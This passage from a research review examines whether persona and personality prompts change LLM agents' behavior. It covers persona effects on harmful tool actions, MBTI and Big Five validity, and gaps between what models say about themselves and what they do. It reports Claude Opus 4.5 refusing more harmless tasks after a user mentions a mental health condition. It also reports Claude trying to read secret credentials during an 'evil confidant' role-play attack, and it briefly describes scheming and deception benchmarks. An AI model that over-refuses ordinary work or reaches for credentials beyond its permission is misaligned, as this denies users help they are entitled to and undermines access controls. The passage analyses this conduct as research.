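Chen and colleagues tested personas only on GPT-4.1, which is now several generations old, in 400 randomly chosen scenarios. They wrote four pairs of contrasting personas, described each persona in about three sentences, and put the description in both the system prompt and the user prompt. None of the descriptions mentions harming anyone.

| Persona | Took the harmful action (RAIR) | Considered it (RACR) |
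|---|---|---|
| None | 20.00% | 23.00% |
| Risk-averse | 17.00% | 20.75% |
| Risk-tolerant | 25.75% | 28.75% |
| Public-first | 17.00% | 19.25% |
| Self-first | 21.75% | 23.75% |
| Long-term oriented | 17.25% | 20.25% |
| Short-term oriented | 20.00% | 22.75% |
| Meticulous | 19.25% | 22.00% |
| Flexible | 19.50% | 22.50% |

Chen and colleagues call the risk-averse, public-first, long-term and meticulous personas safety-friendly. On average, agents with these personas took the harmful action in 17.62% of scenarios and considered it in 20.56%. Agents with the opposite personas took it in 21.75% and considered it in 24.43%. If Chen and colleagues sorted the personas after seeing the results, some gap was inevitable, because one persona in each pair would score lower.

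Much of the difference comes from the risk-tolerant and risk-averse personas, which were 8.75 points apart on the first rate and 8.0 on the second. Without this pair, the average gap in RAIR shrinks from 4.1 points to 2.6. With 400 scenarios each, two independent rates near 20% can differ by about 5.5 points by chance. The personas all faced the same scenarios, so the margin for chance is probably smaller, but only the gap between the two risk personas clearly exceeds it. The meticulous and flexible personas were practically the same.

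This extends the results on gambles to situations where nobody mentions odds or payoffs. However, the risk-tolerant persona includes an instruction to act swiftly "when potential rewards outweigh predictable safety", which comes close to permission to cut corners.

Adding a persona doesn't seem to have made GPT-4.1 more or less harmful on average. The eight personas averaged 19.7%, almost the same as with no persona. The agent made working tool calls and finished its run in at least 94.5% of scenarios under every persona, so the safer personas weren't just more passive.

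The risk personas seem to have mainly changed how often GPT-4.1 considered a harmful action, which it did 115 times with the risk-tolerant persona and 83 times with the risk-averse one. The number of times it considered a harmful action but held back changed little. It did so in 12 of the 400 scenarios without a persona, 12 with the risk-tolerant persona and 15 with the risk-averse one. This interpretation assumes that the written reasoning included every option the model considered, which may not be true.

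### Personas compared with other influences

Chen and colleagues also varied several other things for GPT-4.1. The table gives the lowest and highest RAIR for each.

| What varied | Range of RAIR | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Two settings for the randomness of the output | 18.50–20.50% | 2.00 |
| Telling the agent its environment was real or simulated | 18.75–21.25% | 2.50 |
| Adding a general safety instruction | 17.00–20.00% | 3.00 |
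| Persona | 17.00–25.75% | 8.75 |
| Asking for a judgment instead of an action | 3.25–20.00% | 16.75 |

The persona row is likely to show a larger difference than the other rows because the extremes of eight personas tend to be further apart than two versions of another factor. Even so, the risk-tolerant persona raised the rate more than any other change in the table.

The last row of the table compares answers with actions. GPT-4.1 endorsed the harmful action in 3.25% of cases when asked whether it was ethical, chose it over the acceptable action in 13.50% when it had to pick one, and took it in 20.00% when it could act. The questions used a short outline of each scenario, while the acting agent got the full version and up to ten tool calls, so the gap reflects a longer prompt and more opportunities for harm as well as the effect of acting. It is still large enough to cast doubt on any persona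 study that measures only moral judgments.

The agent was slightly safer when told that its environment was simulated. Chen and colleagues had expected the opposite, but in the same prompt they also told the agent that they were testing the safety of AI agents, which may have made it more careful.

A general instruction to avoid legally or ethically questionable behavior lowered the rate to 17%, the same as the risk-averse and public-first personas. It prevented harmful actions in about 8% of scenarios but introduced new ones in 5%. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs. More specific instructions can have a much larger effect, at least when users openly ask for forbidden things. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls in 16% of runs when the system prompt encouraged tool use, and in 73% when it told the model to check that each action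 was authorized. For Claude, the figures were 74% and 95%.

The choice of model also matters more than the persona. The best and worst of the 21 models were 15 points apart, although that comparison used all 1,396 scenarios. The risk-tolerant persona made GPT-4.1 about as likely to take a harmful action as the worst of those models.

### Thirteen agents on a social network

For the personality comparison on Moltbook, Wilson and colleagues wrote SOUL.md files for four characters, each designed to be either verbose or withholding and either cooperative or competitive. Explainer loves helping others understand, Contrarian challenges any consensus, Oracle makes rare and cryptic statements, and Mirror adapts to whoever it is talking to. Mirror seems to be the withholding and cooperative character, but its file specifies "high volume, high responsiveness", which doesn't fit a withholding character.

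Each agent ran for about 400 sessions. The table gives the range across the four agents in each comparison. Disagreement is the number of phrases such as "I disagree" or "however" per 100 sentences.

| What varied | Words per post or comment | Disagreement | Communities joined in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality file | 9–261 | 3.2–32.7 | 4–9 |
| Model | 96–216 | 13.6–20.2 | 1–6 |
| Rules and memory | 66–93 | 4.8–7.0 | 4–11 |
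| Nothing (control agent) | 92 | 10.8 | 8 |

Personality had the largest effect on length and disagreement, but much of this was agents following explicit instructions. Oracle's file had instructions to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph and never to ask questions, and Oracle averaged nine words and asked none. Contrarian's file had instructions to play devil's advocate, and Contrarian disagreed the most. In their abstract, Wilson and colleagues call personality the dominant influence on behavior, but later in the paper they conclude that no part of the configuration dominates everywhere.

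The written guardrails had a less predictable effect. Two agents, Ghost and Sentinel, had the same cautious rules, including one to think carefully before joining new communities. Ghost, which had no memory, was active in eleven communities, the most of any agent, while Sentinel, which had memory, was active in four. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory explores more because it doesn't form habits. But of the two agents with permissive rules, the one with memory was active in eight communities and the one without in only five.

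Each configuration had only one agent, so it's unclear which of these differences would recur. A second Ghost agent, for example, might have stayed in four communities. The 400 sessions don't solve this problem, because each configuration's sessions come from the same agent in the same week on the network, and most agents carried memories between sessions.

The study also didn't measure safety. The agents posted to a real audience, but Wilson and colleagues counted words, questions, phrases and communities, not leaks, lies or harmful posts. Their results show that a personality file can control how an agent posts on a live platform for a week. We can't tell from Contrarian's constant disagreement whether it would have been more likely than Mirror to reveal its owner's secrets.

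### When the prompt describes the user

Information about the user can also change what an agent does, even if the agent's persona stays the same. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested this with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that involve several steps of tool use. Yildirim gave eight models 176 harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts under three conditions: no information about the user, a short biography (a project coordinator who reads, watches movies and sometimes travels), and the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

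GPT-4o scored how fully the agent completed each task, so a high score is bad on harmful tasks and good on harmless ones. The table shows some of the larger changes.

| Model and type of task | No biography | Biography | Biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2, harmful | 38.9% | 32.1% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, harmful | 51.8% | 46.9% | 45.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, harmful | 13.7% | 11.3% | 9.7% |
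| GPT-5.2, harmless | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmless | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |

The biography and disclosure together significantly lowered completion of harmful tasks in four of the eight models. Adding the disclosure sentence to the biography made no significant difference on these tasks in any model once Yildirim corrected for the number of tests. The biography may also have had an effect simply because it added text before the request, since the study did not test an equally long passage about something else.

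The added caution also made Claude Opus 4.5 refuse more harmless tasks. It refused 27.8% with no biography, 38.1% with one and 46.0% when the user disclosed a mental health condition. Users who mention such a condition could therefore get less help with ordinary tasks. Evaluators who count only harmful actions would miss this effect or record it as an improvement.

These shifts are similar in size to many of the persona effects in *The Shadow Self*, though the two studies measure different things.

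### Sabotage, deception and rule-breaking

Hardly any published experiments give current frontier agents different personalities and then look for sabotage, deception or rule-breaking. *The Shadow Self* comes closest, but it tested personas on only one older model. Other recent studies vary something other than personality.

*SchemeArena* (2026) tests scheming, in which an agent takes hidden or harmful steps toward a goal of its own. Its system prompts describe a character, but it groups them by type of long-term goal, such as acquiring resources or gaining influence. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compares what agents say publicly with what they say off the record. It varies the agents' social roles and relationships instead of their traits, and does not treat differences between the two kinds of statement as covert deception.

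*From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) assigns personas to agents with real tasks, including managing databases and operating computer systems. Its 23 personas specify gender, origin, religion or profession, and some lowered performance by up to 26.2%. The study measured competence, not willingness to do harm, but an agent that gets worse at managing a database could do damage without intending to.

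In some of their attacks on frontier models, Cartagena and Teixeira had the user ask the model to play a character who ignores the rules. Their main results combine these attacks with others, so they don't show the persona's effect separately. In one run, a user asked Claude to play an "evil confidant" who ignores security policies. In its reasoning, Claude identified this as a manipulation attempt and decided not to play the role. It then tried to read four secret credentials anyway, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. The controls did block it, but the same calls would have succeeded in a version of the experiment without them.

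Claude tried to read the credentials without adopting the persona, so a check for persona adoption would have missed the attempt. *The Shadow Self* already has scenarios that could test how personas affect agents' actions. Running the eight personas on the other 20 models would show whether the effect of risk tolerance also appears in models other than GPT-4.1.

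## Do personality types measure anything real, in people or in models?

Chen and colleagues wrote their own personas for the tool-use scenarios, but many of the experiments on games, truthfulness and gambling took theirs from the MBTI or the Big Five. Typologies come with claims drawn from the study of people. Besta and colleagues, for example, start from the idea that some personality types are especially suited to certain tasks, and suggest matching agents to tasks accordingly. Such claims can guide the choice of a persona only if the typology describes people well and a model's "traits" resemble human ones.

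### Are there 16 types of people?

Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers based the MBTI on Carl Jung's theory of psychological types. The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the test, compares a preference for Thinking or Feeling to being left- or right-handed, because people can use both but one comes more naturally. If the comparison is right, scores on each scale should be bimodal, with two peaks and few people in between. A trait that varies by degrees, like height, usually produces a single peak, with most people near the middle.

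*Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model* (McCrae and Costa, 1989) compared the MBTI with a Big Five questionnaire in 468 adults aged 19 to 93, using both self-reports and peer ratings. McCrae and Costa found no support for either-or preferences or distinct types. The MBTI instead measured four fairly independent dimensions, and they concluded that either Jung's theory is wrong or the MBTI captures it poorly. Score distributions in some groups do have two or more peaks. *Multimodal Score Distributions on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator* (Lord, 1958) described this pattern and introduced a statistical test of whether such peaks are due to sampling error.

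If most people are near the middle of a scale, cutting it in two gives different labels to people who are nearly the same. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Typological Approaches to Personality* gives the example of an imaginary friendliness test. Bob scores 11 and Ming scores 13, but the cut-off falls between them, so Bob is an "unfriendly" type and Ming a "friendly" one. Jose scores 16 and Julia 23, and both are "friendly" even though they are 7 points apart.

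People near a cut-off also tend to change type when they retake the test, because a small change in their answers can move them across it. According to The Myers-Briggs Company, about half of people get the same four letters the second time. Critics say this shows the test is unreliable. The company replies that the underlying scales are stable, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 between two sittings up to 15 weeks apart.

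Both sides have their facts right, and the first fact largely follows from the second. Suppose scores form a single bell curve with the cut-off in the middle. If the correlation between the two sittings is $r$, the chance of keeping a letter is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

| Scale | Retest correlation | Expected chance of keeping the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion–Introversion | 0.86 | 83% |
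| Sensing–Intuition | 0.83 | 81% |
| Thinking–Feeling | 0.82 | 81% |
| Judging–Perceiving | 0.81 | 80% |

If the four letters change independently, about 43% of people should keep all four. The actual figure is slightly higher, possibly because the cut-offs don't divide people evenly. Converting scores to letters therefore produces unstable types, even though the underlying scales are respectable.

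The Myers-Briggs Company adds that 90% of people keep at least three letters, that the half who keep all four are eight times as many as random assignment would produce, and that the letter that changes is usually the one with the least clear preference. Random assignment is a very weak standard for comparison. The last point is probably true, but it is to be expected when a continuous scale is split into two categories, and it is a reason to report the score instead of the letter.

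In *Measuring the MBTI ... and coming up short*, Pittenger (1993) concluded that the MBTI does not meet many basic standards for psychological tests. In 2005, he urged "extreme caution" about using it in business, as quoted in *A Critique of The Myers Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)*. In *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)*, Erford, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 193 studies that used one version of the MBTI and noted that most MBTI research does not examine the test's psychometric properties.

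### What the types leave out and what they predict

The MBTI has no scale for neuroticism. The Myers-Briggs Company says this was deliberate, since neither Jung nor Myers included it in their theories. The company also publishes an analysis of seven studies, totaling 2,243 people, that compares the MBTI with the Big Five. The table omits the direction of each correlation, which depends only on which end of the scale counts as high.

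| MBTI scale | Closest Big Five trait | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion–Introversion | Extraversion | 0.79 | 62% |
| Sensing–Intuition | Openness | 0.65 | 42% |
| Judging–Perceiving | Conscientiousness | 0.53 | 28% |
| Thinking–Feeling | Agreeableness | 0.42 | 18% |

Even after correction for measurement error, neuroticism correlates with introversion at only 0.27 and even less with the other three MBTI scales, so an MBTI profile contains very little information about how anxious or emotionally stable someone is.

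The Myers-Briggs Company argues that anyone who considers the MBTI invalid would have to say the same of the Big Five, because the two overlap. *Are Scores on the MBTI Totally Meaningless*, an essay on the company's website, also argues that the MBTI should predict important life outcomes because its scales are similar to those of the Big Five, which do predict them. This argument works reasonably well for extraversion, but much less well for Thinking and Feeling. Suppose agreeableness correlates with some outcome at 0.30. If agreeableness is the only link between the outcome and the Thinking–Feeling score, that score will correlate with the outcome at 0.30 × 0.42, or about 0.13, where 0.42 is the correlation between agreeableness and the score. Replacing the score with a letter reduces the correlation by another fifth, to about 0.10, if the scores follow a bell curve and are split in the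 middle.

Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka (2024) found that the Big Five predicted life outcomes better than an MBTI-style test did. The best evidence linking MBTI types to behavior comes from a study summarized by The Myers-Briggs Company. Researchers asked 160 students to rate imaginary managers of each type, then compared those ratings with other people's ratings of 4,450 real managers. Real managers resembled the imaginary managers of their own type and differed from those of the opposite type. This suggests that the type descriptions are somewhat accurate on average, but an average over thousands of managers is weak evidence of what any one of them will do.

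In another study the company cites, 1,886 people rated how well various type descriptions fitted them. On average, people of each of the 16 types rated their own type's description highest, which is a good answer to critics who say that MBTI descriptions, like horoscopes, fit everyone. However, the study shows that people describe themselves consistently and does not test their behavior, because the test results and the ratings are both self-descriptions.

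### The Big Five and single acts

The Big Five avoid some of these problems. They give each person a position on five scales, so nobody changes category because of a two-point difference, and they include neuroticism. They are still a poor guide to what someone will do on one occasion. The psychologist Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that correlations between trait scores and behavior in a particular situation rarely exceed about 0.30. By the formula above, at a correlation of 0.30, a person who is above average on a trait would have only a 60% chance of being above average on the behavior.

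Traits predict average behavior much better than they predict single acts. If each of ten acts correlates with a trait at 0.30 and the acts have nothing else in common, the average of the ten correlates with the trait at about 0.7. An agreeable person is likely to be kinder than most over a month, but may still be rude to a particular caller. Safety often depends on single acts, such as whether an agent deletes a database, and the Big Five would predict these weakly even if a model had human traits.

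### The case that models have measurable traits

Serapio-García and colleagues make the most careful case that personality tests can work on models. They tested 18 models for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the thing it is supposed to measure. A test needs to pass several checks:

- Reliability: a model should give consistent answers to items about the same trait.
- Convergent validity: two questionnaires for the same trait should give similar scores.
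- Discriminant validity: a trait's score should correlate more strongly with the same trait on the other questionnaire than with different traits. Serapio-García and colleagues wanted an average gap of at least 0.40.
- Criterion validity: scores should relate to other things in the way they do in people. Agreeable people, for example, are less aggressive.

The table shows results for some of the models.

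| Model | Average correlation between questionnaires | Average gap to other traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B, before instruction training | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B, after instruction training | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Instruction tuning made the largest difference, and larger instruction-tuned models generally did better. Criterion validity improved too. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity. Prompts could also shift one trait without changing the others much, and in the four models tested on a writing task, the assigned personality affected their social media posts.

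In a human sample, the variation behind these numbers comes from differences between people. Here it came from running one model many times with different instructions and short biographies, such as that of an animal shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli. A correlation of 0.90 between questionnaires therefore means that when GPT-4o plays someone as extraverted on one questionnaire, it does so on the other too. This is a real ability that persona conditioning needs. But the criteria for criterion validity were 11 more psychometric tests, so a model could pass by knowing how a conscientious person's answers usually fit together.

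Serapio-García and colleagues note that the reliability and validity of models' personality test results rose along with scores on reading comprehension and reasoning benchmarks, and they propose that the same mechanisms drive both. If so, larger models may have better psychometric results because they understand the questions better, even if their dispositions are no more stable.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

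A model can also give answers that hardly any person would. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) looked at pairs of opposite items, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". Questionnaires include both so that a person who tends to agree with everything doesn't get an extreme score. Researchers reverse the scores on items like the second, so that disagreeing with "I am introverted" counts toward extraversion.

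Sühr and colleagues defined agree bias as the average score on the ordinary items minus the average on the reversed ones. It is about zero for someone who answers consistently. A program that always chose "strongly agree" would score 5 on the ordinary items and 1 on the reversed ones, a bias of 4. The average bias was close to zero in a sample of just over a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's bias was larger than 89% of people's, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

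This bias can produce ordinary-looking trait scores. On a questionnaire with equal numbers of both kinds of item, the program that always agrees would score exactly 3 on every trait. A researcher who saw only those scores might conclude that the program had a perfectly average personality.

Sühr and colleagues then tested for measurement invariance, the property that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two populations. Formally,

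$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

where $x$ is the set of answers, $w$ is the person's true level of the trait and $v$ is the group the person belongs to. Once we know how extraverted two people are, knowing that one is from Boston and the other from San Francisco should not change the answers we expect. Without this property, equal scores in two groups need not mean equal traits.

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item Big Five questionnaire 100 times in each of several set-ups, most of them with short personas. People's answers to this questionnaire form five groups, one for each trait, but none of the models' answers did so in any set-up. The researchers conclude that either the models lack a human kind of personality or the questionnaire measures something else in them. In both cases, a model's agreeableness score doesn't mean what the same score would mean for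 a person.

The items may have failed to form five groups partly because the personas, made up of lines such as "I love to hike", did not vary enough on all five traits. The models are also old. The result does not contradict what Serapio-García and colleagues found, because scores for the same trait can agree across two questionnaires even if the individual items don't group together as they do in people.

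### Flattering and unstable answers

Models also tend to describe themselves favorably. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models described themselves as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable than smaller models did, and as less neurotic, Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic. Some scores were outside the range typical of people. Salecha and colleagues described this kind of social-desirability bias in 2024, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) notes that it increases with a model's capability. Post-training may have given larger models better dispositions, or it may have taught them to describe themselves more favorably. Safety evaluators need to know which of these happened, but they can't learn it from a questionnaire.

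Tosato and colleagues were mainly interested in whether a model gives the same answers twice. Their test framework, PERSIST, collected more than two million responses from over two dozen models with up to 671 billion parameters. They used a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad, and changed one condition at a time:

| Change | Effect on the variability of answers |
|---|---|
| 250 random question orders | Even the largest models had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale |
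| 100 rewordings of the questions | More variable than reordering in models above 50 billion parameters |
| Keeping earlier questions and answers in view | More variable in smaller models, less in larger ones |
| Reasoning before answering | More variable in most cases |
| Rewriting human-specific items for language models | No significant change |

The last row rules out the items' original wording as the cause of the instability. Tosato and colleagues had changed "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, and the answers remained just as unstable. The effect of question order may also help explain why Serapio-García and colleagues got such orderly results. They scored each item separately so that other items could not influence it. That is sensible for measuring a trait cleanly, but an agent at work always has its earlier steps in its context.

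Tosato and colleagues' conclusion that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behavior seems too strong. If a model answered 4 in nine runs and 5 in a tenth, its answers would have a standard deviation of 0.3. Many people would probably waver about as much on a vague statement about themselves, but the study has no comparable figure for people who answer the same items in 250 different orders. It also measured questionnaire answers, so it can't show that a model would act inconsistently.

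The paper's abstract also reports that misaligned personas are more variable than the default assistant. In the results, though, the increase is significant only for a persona with schizophrenia, and a model might give erratic answers because it is playing that part. A Buddhist monk persona made answers more consistent. The safest lesson for persona experiments is that a single run of a questionnaire in one fixed order is too little to show that a persona has taken effect.

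### A questionnaire written for models

Critics of these tests have mostly used questionnaires written for people. Models might describe themselves accurately if asked about something other than human traits, so Contreras tested this by writing a questionnaire about things that language models do.

Contreras listed 12 tendencies that earlier research had found to vary between models, including sycophancy, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested detail. For each one, he wrote 20 statements for the model to rate and 5 multiple-choice scenarios, 300 items in all. He gave every item to 25 models from 17 developers 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The answers to the rated statements formed five groups, or factors, and Contreras kept the 100 statements that fitted them best.

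This questionnaire is very good by the usual internal standards. Its factors had reliabilities of at least 0.93, where 0.70 is a common minimum. The factors reappeared almost unchanged in separate analyses of each half of the runs, but they did not match the Big Five.

For the comparison with behavior, each model answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times, which produced 2,500 responses. The prompts gave the models a chance to show the tendencies without requiring them to. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the responses, and three language-model judges rated all 2,500. The table shows how well the human ratings matched the models' self-descriptions and the judges' ratings.

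| Factor | What a high score means | Self-report and human ratings | Human and judge ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, gives structured and engaged answers | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
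| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

A correlation of 0.09 is close to zero. Noise in the human ratings would have limited even a perfect self-report to a correlation between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the factor, but 0.09 is far below that range. People and judges agreed fairly well with each other, so the models did differ in ways that observers could see.

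Guardedness is the factor that matters most for safety and the one people rated most consistently. Claude Opus 4.6's self-description was far less guarded than the average model's, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-description was close to average, but people rated it among the most guarded. Asking these two models how cautious they are would therefore not help someone choose between them.

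Verbosity was the partial exception, at 0.40, or 71% of its ceiling. Even for verbosity, self-reports barely predicted how many words a model wrote ($r = 0.12$), though they predicted how often it offered further help somewhat better ($r = 0.35$).

Two kinds of self-report did not agree either. Contreras ranked the models by their ratings of statements and then by their choices in the scenarios, and the two rankings were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Both sets of items covered the same 12 tendencies, so this may be the strongest evidence that a better questionnaire will not solve the problem.

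On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings from language models acting as judges, but only at 0.18 with human ratings. A team that checked its questionnaire only against automated judges could have missed this gap and concluded that the questionnaire worked. Contreras calls the pattern only suggestive because it rests on a single test with 25 models.

The small number of models also makes the estimate for each factor uncertain. The plausible range is −0.49 to 0.16 for guardedness and −0.21 to 0.46 for responsiveness, so a moderate link is still possible for some factors. The average is more certain, with a range of −0.07 to 0.18.

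Contreras compared different models in their default characters, so the results might not apply to personas. A persona prompt can move a model's conscientiousness score from one end of the scale to the other, and a change that large may also affect behavior. But in the truthfulness experiments, GPT-4.1's self-rated conscientiousness was a poor predictor of its performance.

### The check in the MBTI games

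To check their MBTI prompts before the games, Besta and colleagues had each of the 16 personas take the free 60-item online test at 16Personalities five times. The scores separated the types clearly on three of the four scales, and less clearly on the fourth, Sensing versus Intuition. Besta and colleagues concluded that the prompts reliably produced the intended traits.

However, the prompt contained four example answers along with the persona, one per scale, each matching the target type. A model playing an introvert could therefore have passed by continuing the pattern in the examples, without taking on any character. The weaker result for Sensing and Intuition shows that the examples did not guarantee success, but the check still can't separate their effect from the persona's. Testing one group of agents with only the examples and another with only the persona would have separated the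 two effects.

Even without examples, the test would be easy to pass. The Myers-Briggs Company advises employers against using the MBTI in hiring partly because its items are not written to hide which preference they measure, so applicants can give the answers they think the employer wants. A model that has just read its persona can likewise choose the answers that fit it.

The check also used a different test from the one that gave the personas their names. 16Personalities explains in *Our Framework* that it uses the MBTI's letters but replaces Jung's concepts with a reworked Big Five, and adds a fifth scale for confidence and sensitivity to stress. It defines Thinking types as people who "see efficiency as more important than cooperation", and Feeling types as less competitive. The MBTI defines the two types by whether people make decisions by logic or by their values and the effect on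 others. If GPT-4o had learned the 16Personalities definition, its Thinking agents were close to simply following that definition when they frequently defected in the games.

Finally, Besta and colleagues report the check for GPT-4o mini, not for the GPT-4o model that played the games. These problems weaken the claim that personality types caused the difference in defection rates, but they don't undermine the difference itself, which the researchers measured directly.

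### Can an invalid typology still make a good prompt?

Besta and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists have criticized the MBTI, citing Stein and Swan's 2019 critique among others. They respond that the four scales can be treated as continuous, so that an INTJ becomes a set of four numbers. This addresses the cut-off problem in theory, but it gives up the types. Their experiments still used 16 fixed personas, and the four scales, even if continuous, don't measure neuroticism.

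A better defense is that a prompt doesn't have to be true to work. "You are Sherlock Holmes" can change how a model answers, although Holmes never existed. The internet is full of descriptions of INTJs, so a model trained on them can produce a recognizable character from those four letters, regardless of McCrae and Costa's 1989 findings about people. On this view, a developer only has to check whether the prompt produces the desired behavior, and neither human psychology nor the model's inner traits matter.

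This is convincing for any behavior that the developer has tested. If Feeling prompts make an agent cooperate more in a particular negotiation, the developer can use them there. Validity matters when someone wants to predict untested behavior, because it is the reason to expect a trait to show up in many situations. Besta and colleagues rely on it when they cite introverts' higher honesty score in the games to recommend such profiles for healthcare. Evidence about people can't support that recommendation, since The Myers-Briggs Company itself warns that preferences do not indicate ability and that nobody should use the MBTI to assign people to roles.

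Four-letter type codes are also an imprecise way to ask for a character. 16Personalities points out that five people who each call themselves an INFJ may mean five different things, because several systems use the same codes. A model's training text probably covers all of these systems, and the mix may differ between models. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by writing out the intended behavior, but the code then adds little.

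Big Five prompts need the same kind of testing, because the Big Five's advantage in predicting people's lives doesn't carry over to a model that fails measurement invariance. The prompts are still more practical in some ways. A developer can change one trait at a time, ask for different degrees of it, and include neuroticism. An experimenter can test several levels of agreeableness to see where a model's behavior changes, which the Myers-Briggs choice between thinking (T) and feeling (F) doesn't allow.

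## Is it the trait or the wording that changes behavior?

Similar persona prompts have produced very different results. When Sakai and colleagues set GPT-4o's agreeableness to 1, it stopped cooperating with every opponent. Fitz and colleagues' careless persona nearly halved GPT-4.1's truthfulness score. But *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) concluded that personas change how models describe themselves and have little effect on what they do.

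The difference may depend on whether a prompt gives the model a lasting trait or only hints at how to behave in the current task.

### A persona that changed only the self-description

Han and colleagues tested 12 post-trained models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model filled in a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation (self-control and goal-directed behavior), then did several tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, it was told that good cards add points and that a bad card subtracts points and ends the game, and it chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. In a sycophancy test, it answered a moral dilemma with yes or no, then saw the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. The other tasks measured implicit social bias, how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it stated the same confidence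 twice.

Without assigned personalities, about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone would make about 5% significant, so the self-reports were related to behavior. But 52% of the significant links went in the direction found in people, which is about what chance would produce. Only Qwen3 235B matched the human directions reliably more often than chance, for 82% of its links.

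Averaging over models hides some of these links. Higher self-reported agreeableness was associated with less sycophancy in the six small models and more sycophancy in the six large ones. Both associations were significant, but the estimate for all 12 models was close to zero.

Han and colleagues then assigned personas, using three prompt formats. One prompt was "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." Another described a character who is disciplined, persistent and goal-oriented. To measure the effect, they tried to predict from a model's answers whether it had a persona. Their regression gives a coefficient $\beta$ for each feature of the answers. When a feature rises by one standard deviation, the odds that the persona is present are multiplied by $e^{\beta}$.

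| Persona | Clue | $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulated | Cards turned over | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

The personas were evident in the questionnaire answers but almost undetectable in behavior, though at least one prompt format had a significant but small effect on sycophancy.

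These results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. They cover two persona-task pairs, and both personas are socially desirable. None of the models was a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers). The regression estimates one coefficient for all 12 models, so if a persona made some models more sycophantic and others less, the effects would partly cancel.

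*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested whether the Big Five were too broad to predict specific acts. The team asked 11 models about the exact behavior in the coming task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in the game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted behavior in three of the four tasks, with an average correlation of 0.40, about as well as people's intentions predict their actions. The best Big Five traits had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. In the fourth task, on implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers.

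When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation between answers and behavior fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty. Kocielnik and colleagues explain that a model that has just evaluated a way of behaving tends to adopt it without being told to, so a questionnaire item can work as a mild instruction.

Assigning the models 30 different characters made their self-reports more consistent across conversations. But in the nine models whose self-reports did not predict behavior across conversations, the characters did not make those reports better predictors. The characters could still have changed behavior, because a persona could change both what a model says about itself and what it does without making its self-reports predict its behavior.

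### Hostile teams in three kinds of work

Personality prompts also affected talk and results differently in an experiment with teams of agents. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, gave every agent in a team the same personality. The low-agreeableness prompt described the agent as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish", as well as distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic. Teams of three wrote computer games, teams of five developed research ideas, and pairs bargained over the price of a product. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3.1, and newer models have since replaced all four.

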